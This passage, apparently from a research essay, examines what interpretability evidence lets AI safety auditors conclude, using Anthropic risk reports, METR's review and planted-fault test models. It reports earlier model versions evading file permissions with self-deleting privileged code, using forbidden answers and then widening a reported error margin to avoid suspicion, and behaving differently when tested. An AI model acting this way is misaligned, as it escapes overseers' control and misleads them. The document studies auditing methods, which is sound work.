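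We can distinguish the circuits by giving a node its value from a different input. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the model's output changes to 1, but the circuit {B} predicts that it will stay at 0. The circuit {A} is wrong in the same way when we set B to 1. Only {A, B}, which is the whole model, predicts both results, so these interventions rule out the two smaller circuits.

We knew which nodes to change in this example, but in a language model a second route may become active only for some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. Until someone finds those interventions, we can accurately say only that either route is enough, even if one has fewer edges.

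## What an audit may conclude from a discovered mechanism

Researchers who find one of a network's two routes to a behaviour have made a real discovery, but they may know nothing about the other route. In a safety audit, the other route can matter more. Auditors look for misalignment, which means that a model might deceive people, sabotage work or pursue goals its developers never intended. If auditors find a mechanism behind a model's deception and the developer removes it, someone still has to check whether the model has a second one.

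Developers have begun to cite evidence from inside their models to argue that those models are safe. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic and rely on learned features, probes and steering rather than circuits.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

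Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes an open-ended investigation of the model's internals. Researchers spent several person-weeks on it, working partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that this work would have exposed a misaligned goal active in many different contexts. It didn't expect the work to expose one that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

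This conclusion is careful, but the argument gives only the length of the investigation and not how much of the model's computation the researchers could explain, so readers can't tell what probability "likely" stands for. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to rely on them alone, so it combines evidence from them with other evidence, such as behavioural tests and the model's limited ability to keep secrets.

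Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, gives much more detail. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbaliser, which turns a model's activations into short summaries in plain language. The autoencoder covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of these methods.

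One experiment started from a transcript in which the model was searching for login credentials. When the researchers steered against a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped considering the search and did its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced the search, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate steering towards the feature made the misaligned action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

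The feature clearly affects the behaviour, but strengthening it does not always increase misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that it represents both the forbidden idea and a sense that the idea is bad, which at high strength sets off a "guilt/refusal circuit". This is an interpretation of the steering results, and no one has traced and tested such a circuit.

The card also describes two cases in which earlier versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it put code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code explained this innocently as a way to keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the clean-up commands, features related to strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup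 to avoid detection". This evidence is useful because the code itself is consistent with both the innocent explanation and a cover-up.

In the other case, researchers had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it, and then widened the margin of error it reported to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. None of the concerning features was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident.

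Unlike the others, that last inference relies on finding nothing. It is plausible here because related features became active later in the same transcript, so the tools could detect at least some thoughts of this kind. But the tools would also have found nothing if the model had represented an intention in another layer, or in a direction the autoencoder had missed.

### Noticing tests without mentioning them

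A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the test misleading. Anthropic therefore looked for evaluation awareness inside Mythos Preview during automated behavioural audits, in which another model plays out scenarios with it. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing.

The researchers found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the turns with awareness, the model didn't mention it. As a control, they applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, and it indicated awareness in only seven (0.3%).

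Nobody was testing the model in the control sessions, so the seven turns are probably false alarms. Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. The control doesn't measure misses. To measure those, researchers would need a set of turns in which they already knew that the model had noticed a test without mentioning it. A probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of the two tools must be missing cases or raising false alarms.

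Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour by steering an earlier version of the model against three directions related to tests, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. So these representations contribute to some of the model's good behaviour in tests.

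The researchers read or changed a signal and watched what happened while the rest of the model kept running, so none of these findings has a faithfulness score in the sense used for circuits. This method is a good way to find out what a feature does, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour has other causes.

### Test models with known faults

Auditors can find out what an audit would miss by running it on a model with a planted fault. In a 2025 exercise, investigators looked for a hidden objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The table shows this exercise and later ones, as described in the Opus 4.6 report and in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

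| Test models | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle fault that its makers worked hard to hide | Human investigators | Found the fault and its cause |
| Ten versions of Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly | Automated behavioural audit | Found 7 |
| Four Sonnet 4 models with subtle misalignment from realistic training | Automated behavioural audit and a brief manual review | Found all 4 |
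| Three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs and two harmless models | A person working with an automated agent | Found all 3, with no false alarms |
| One model that adds bugs to code only after several sessions with the same memory file | Alignment audit | Missed it |

The investigators who found the hidden objective used several methods, a subset of those that Anthropic later used on Opus 4.6. Their success is evidence that audits can work, but it doesn't measure how much features or probes add.

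The model that the audit missed is the most informative case. The auditors never created the situation that triggered its harmful behaviour. The model hadn't learned to hide this behaviour or avoid mentioning it. Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use does detect the behaviour, and the company considers the miss consistent with its view that audits may overlook rare behaviour.

Anthropic distinguishes two forms of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has the same bad goal in most situations, even if it rarely acts on it. In context-dependent misalignment, the model has the bad goal only in certain situations, perhaps very rare ones, and is otherwise safe. Anthropic suggests measuring coherence by the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, which we could calculate only with perfect interpretability. If the share is one half, a random sample of 1,000 inputs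 will almost certainly include some that trigger it. If the share is one in a million, the sample has about a 0.1% chance of including any.

### The August 2026 report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this distinction. It argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. For severe misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low. The second claim is more modest and fits the test models' results better, because it allows that such misalignment may exist.

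According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, most of this depends on Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, so a seriously misaligned model would probably have left signs. In the post's summary, many of the later claims treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would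 have revealed a higher risk.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not repeat its measurements. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions didn't change. Having only the report is a serious limitation when the evidence comes from inside the model, because a reader can follow an argument about a feature but can't check whether the same tool finds similar features in a null model.

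### Contribution and absence

"This mechanism contributes to the behaviour" and "nothing else produces the behaviour" are different claims, and they need different evidence.

To support a claim that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, auditors alter the mechanism, leave the rest of the model running, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after comparable alterations elsewhere. They can do this without explaining most of the model. If steering against a feature reliably stops a model from searching for credentials, the feature affects the search, even if other parts of the model do too. The main precaution is to keep the altered activations close to values the model produces on its own. Otherwise the auditors may create the effect they report, as happened with the rule in Llama that seemed to add 7.

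A claim that something is absent from a network depends on the residual, which is everything the auditors haven't explained. The usual test of a circuit is particularly weak evidence for such a claim. It switches off the rest of the network, including any other route to the behaviour, so it can't show whether another route exists.

| Test | Result | What the auditors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit with the rest ablated | The behaviour remains | The circuit is enough on these prompts |
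| Ablate the circuit and run the rest | The behaviour weakens | The circuit contributes on these prompts |
| Ablate the circuit and run the rest | The behaviour disappears | Nothing else is enough on these prompts, unless the ablation damaged the model more generally |

The last result is the closest to an absence claim, but it covers only the prompts in the test. Suppose auditors found a circuit for adding bugs to code, and ablating it stopped the model from adding them. If the auditors tested only single sessions, they could still have missed a second mechanism that becomes active after several sessions with the same memory file.

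Finding nothing can still be good evidence of absence, if the search would probably have found something. Let h be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and let d be the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden goal is

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

Suppose the prior probability of a hidden goal, h, is 10%. If the chance that the audit would detect such a goal, d, is 90%, a clean audit reduces the probability of a hidden goal to about 1%. If d is 30%, it reduces it only to about 7%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on d, which we know little about. The automated audit found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for the true detection rate. Even that range assumes a real hidden goal would be as easy to find as the planted behaviours,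 which were oddities that Anthropic wrote into its instructions to an older model.

The formula doesn't include the size of a circuit. Interpretability depends on how much of the relevant computation the researchers can see, because they can't find a mechanism in a part of the model that their tools leave out. They could miss one in the error nodes of an attribution graph, for example.

### A thousand matching prompts

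Suppose auditors test a circuit on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a large collection, none of which were used to find the circuit. If the circuit gives the same answer as the full model every time, the result seems almost conclusive.

If the circuit disagreed with the model on a share p of the collection, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 1,000 prompts would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the circuit disagrees with the model on no more than about 0.3% of the collection. A popular model could easily receive 100 million similar queries, and at that rate the circuit could disagree with it on up to about 300,000 of them.

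| Prompts tested, all matching | Highest mismatch rate (95% confidence) | Mismatches allowed in 100 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

To bring the last column down to one, the auditors would have to test more queries than the model will answer. The figures in that column are upper limits. The true number of mismatches could be zero, or most of them could be harmless. But if the model has a second mechanism that produces different answers, those answers will be among the mismatches.

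The limit of 0.3% is the same for a circuit with three edges as for one with 30,000. Size matters only if the auditors use the same prompts to choose the circuit and to test it. If they chose the best of K possible circuits, the limit becomes

p = 1 − (0.05/K)^(1/1000),

because each wrong circuit had its own chance of matching by luck. ACDC's circuit for comparing years has 68 edges, and GPT-2 Small contains about 2⁷⁰⁰ possible circuits of that size. Even if such a circuit matched on all 1,000 prompts, this formula would guarantee only that it disagrees with the model on at most 39% of the collection. For a circuit the size of the one for animacy, with 1,342 edges out of 11,611, the figure is 98%.

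Reused prompts therefore give a better guarantee for small circuits, because there are fewer small circuits to choose from. This is a sound reason to prefer them when data are scarce, though auditors who can collect another 1,000 prompts don't need to rely on it.

These limits apply only to the kind of prompt in the collection. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 deployed queries comes from an agent that has used the same memory file for several sessions. A random sample of 1,000 deployed queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, but 100 million deployed queries would contain about 10,000. If the auditors' collection has no such prompts, testing more of it won't show how the model behaves on them. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem, since a model that recognises tests may behave differently on deployed queries that the auditors thought were similar to their test prompts.

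A mechanism could improve on these limits if it let auditors reason about inputs they hadn't tried. ARC's example of a catastrophe with three independent causes illustrates this, and formal bounds go further by covering every input in a stated set. But auditors have to prove or test the reasoning, and showing that the mechanism matches the network on sampled prompts isn't enough.

### What each view would have an audit report

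*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting rules that don't depend on any one view of explanation. Researchers should first state which questions about the model the explanation is meant to answer, which forms of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. The residual is then the average error,

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e),

where e is the explanation, q is a question drawn from the chosen set, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. A question might be what the model would output if someone set a certain neuron to zero. If several explanations do equally well, the researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one. They should also give the uncertainty in their results, compare them with null models, and say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

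The paper points out that researchers can still choose a set of questions that favours their preferred explanation. Its rules only make that choice visible. Using the paper's notation is optional, as long as researchers can say what they chose when asked.

The five views would each add requirements of their own.

| View | What the audit would have to report |
|---|---|
| Smallest part | The components, the granularity, the ablation, the faithfulness, the form of minimality tested, and what else was running |
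| Shortest description | The code used, the bits for the mechanism, the bits for its errors, and a list of the errors |
| Shorter proof or less surprise | The inputs covered, the bound or estimate, and how its accuracy and computing time compare with sampling |
| Map to a simpler algorithm | The algorithm, the maps allowed, the accuracy of swaps on new kinds of input, and the same search on a null model |
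| Fit to the question | The question and contrast, fixed before the results, and the decision that depends on the answer |

On the first view, an audit would report the smallest circuit, which is a poor basis for claiming that something is absent. The search is designed to discard any route the behaviour can do without, but an auditor who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know every component that could produce it under some condition. A thorough audit would therefore also list what the search removed, especially components such as the backup name movers, which matter only when something else fails.

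Description length has a different weakness, which is that it gives very little weight to rare events. Suppose an explanation correctly describes a model's behaviour on all but one of a million queries, and on that one the model sabotages its user's work. Identifying that query takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so an explanation thousands of bits long could omit the sabotage and still have close to the shortest total length. An average error such as L(e) has the same problem. One serious error can matter more than thousands of trivial ones, so the table requires the errors themselves as well as their total length.

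Of the items in the table, only a proof could by itself support a claim that something is absent, and only for the inputs and property it covers. If ARC's programme succeeds, a mechanistic estimate could put an upper limit on how often something happens. A map to an algorithm supports only the conclusion that the network responded as the algorithm does to the swaps researchers tried. An algorithm with no variable for deception doesn't show that the model never deceives anyone, because the network may behave differently on other inputs.

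On the fifth view, auditors may ask from the start whether anything else produces the behaviour. This is the right question for many audits, but answering it may require an account of nearly the whole network. Auditors can't answer the easier question of why the model misbehaved in one transcript and then present that as an answer to the harder one.

Current practice falls far short of all these standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a company's model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on benchmarks. Reporting a large residual would be better than not reporting one, because reviewers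 could see the limits of the evidence.

### Partial accounts still find faults

Many interpretability researchers would object that these requirements discourage useful work. Without a full account of Mythos Preview, researchers still found that features for strategic manipulation became active during a cover-up, and that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so. If an audit had to explain most of a model before reporting anything, these findings would have been missing from the system card.

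This is right about discoveries of faults, which researchers can often confirm without the explanation that led to them, for example by reading the transcript or reproducing the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its framework, because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. A tool that produces ten leads may be well worth using even if only two are real.

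The same tool is much less useful when it finds nothing, and that is mainly when the requirements matter. Auditors who report "we found no concerning features" should also state what share of known faults their search finds, and in which situations. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much the result reflects the model rather than the limits of the search.

### Whether behavioural tests do as well

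A more damaging objection is that auditors could skip the circuit. If they test the model on 1,000 random prompts and it never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on at most 0.3% of similar prompts. Comparing the circuit with the model gave them the same limit, but testing the model takes less work and directly measures the behaviour they care about.

Anthropic's exercises support this objection to some extent. Its automated behavioural audit found most of the planted faults, and behavioural monitoring can detect the one model that the alignment audit missed. Internal methods sometimes explained less than simpler ones. When researchers tried to work out why some kinds of misbehaviour in Mythos Preview had increased later in training, they had difficulty tracing the changes to particular features, partly because the features' effects had also changed. In some cases they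 found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

A circuit that researchers have checked only by sampling adds nothing to the statistical guarantee. It can still be useful in other ways, such as helping auditors decide where to look. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes on unusual inputs that a random sample might never have included.

The other is to make behavioural tests more trustworthy. An auditor can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it behaves well only because it has detected the test. When Anthropic steered a model against its representations of being tested, the model was somewhat more willing to assist misuse than ordinary tests had shown. This is the strongest practical case for internal evidence in an audit, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves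 only when it believes a situation is real, and it didn't use the steering in its most realistic tests.

### If full accounts never come

The last objection is that auditors may never be able to explain enough of a network to support an absence claim. ARC has not yet fully explained even its 432-parameter model, and Christiano thinks explanations for large networks will more likely than not be too hard to find. If so, auditors of large networks could never rule anything out under a rule that requires them to explain nearly everything first.

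Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that the attempt is worth making because existing methods of alignment and control may stop working. He puts the chance that they break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30%. A mechanistic account could help if they do. If researchers knew why a model gives true answers during training, they might predict that it would stop once its inputs indicated that training was over. A behavioural test on training data would show only that the answers were true.

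However, auditors can make narrower claims without a complete account. They might rule out one mechanism, or cover one limited set of inputs, and state what remains. They can also combine an incomplete audit with safeguards that don't depend on it. Anthropic assesses separately whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether its monitoring and security would stop the attempt, so the second assessment can make up for gaps in the first.

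This is a reasonable way to proceed, but it doesn't make an incomplete explanation evidence of absence. The argument then depends more on other premises, which also need evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models couldn't yet do catastrophic harm. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if nobody finds anything new inside them.
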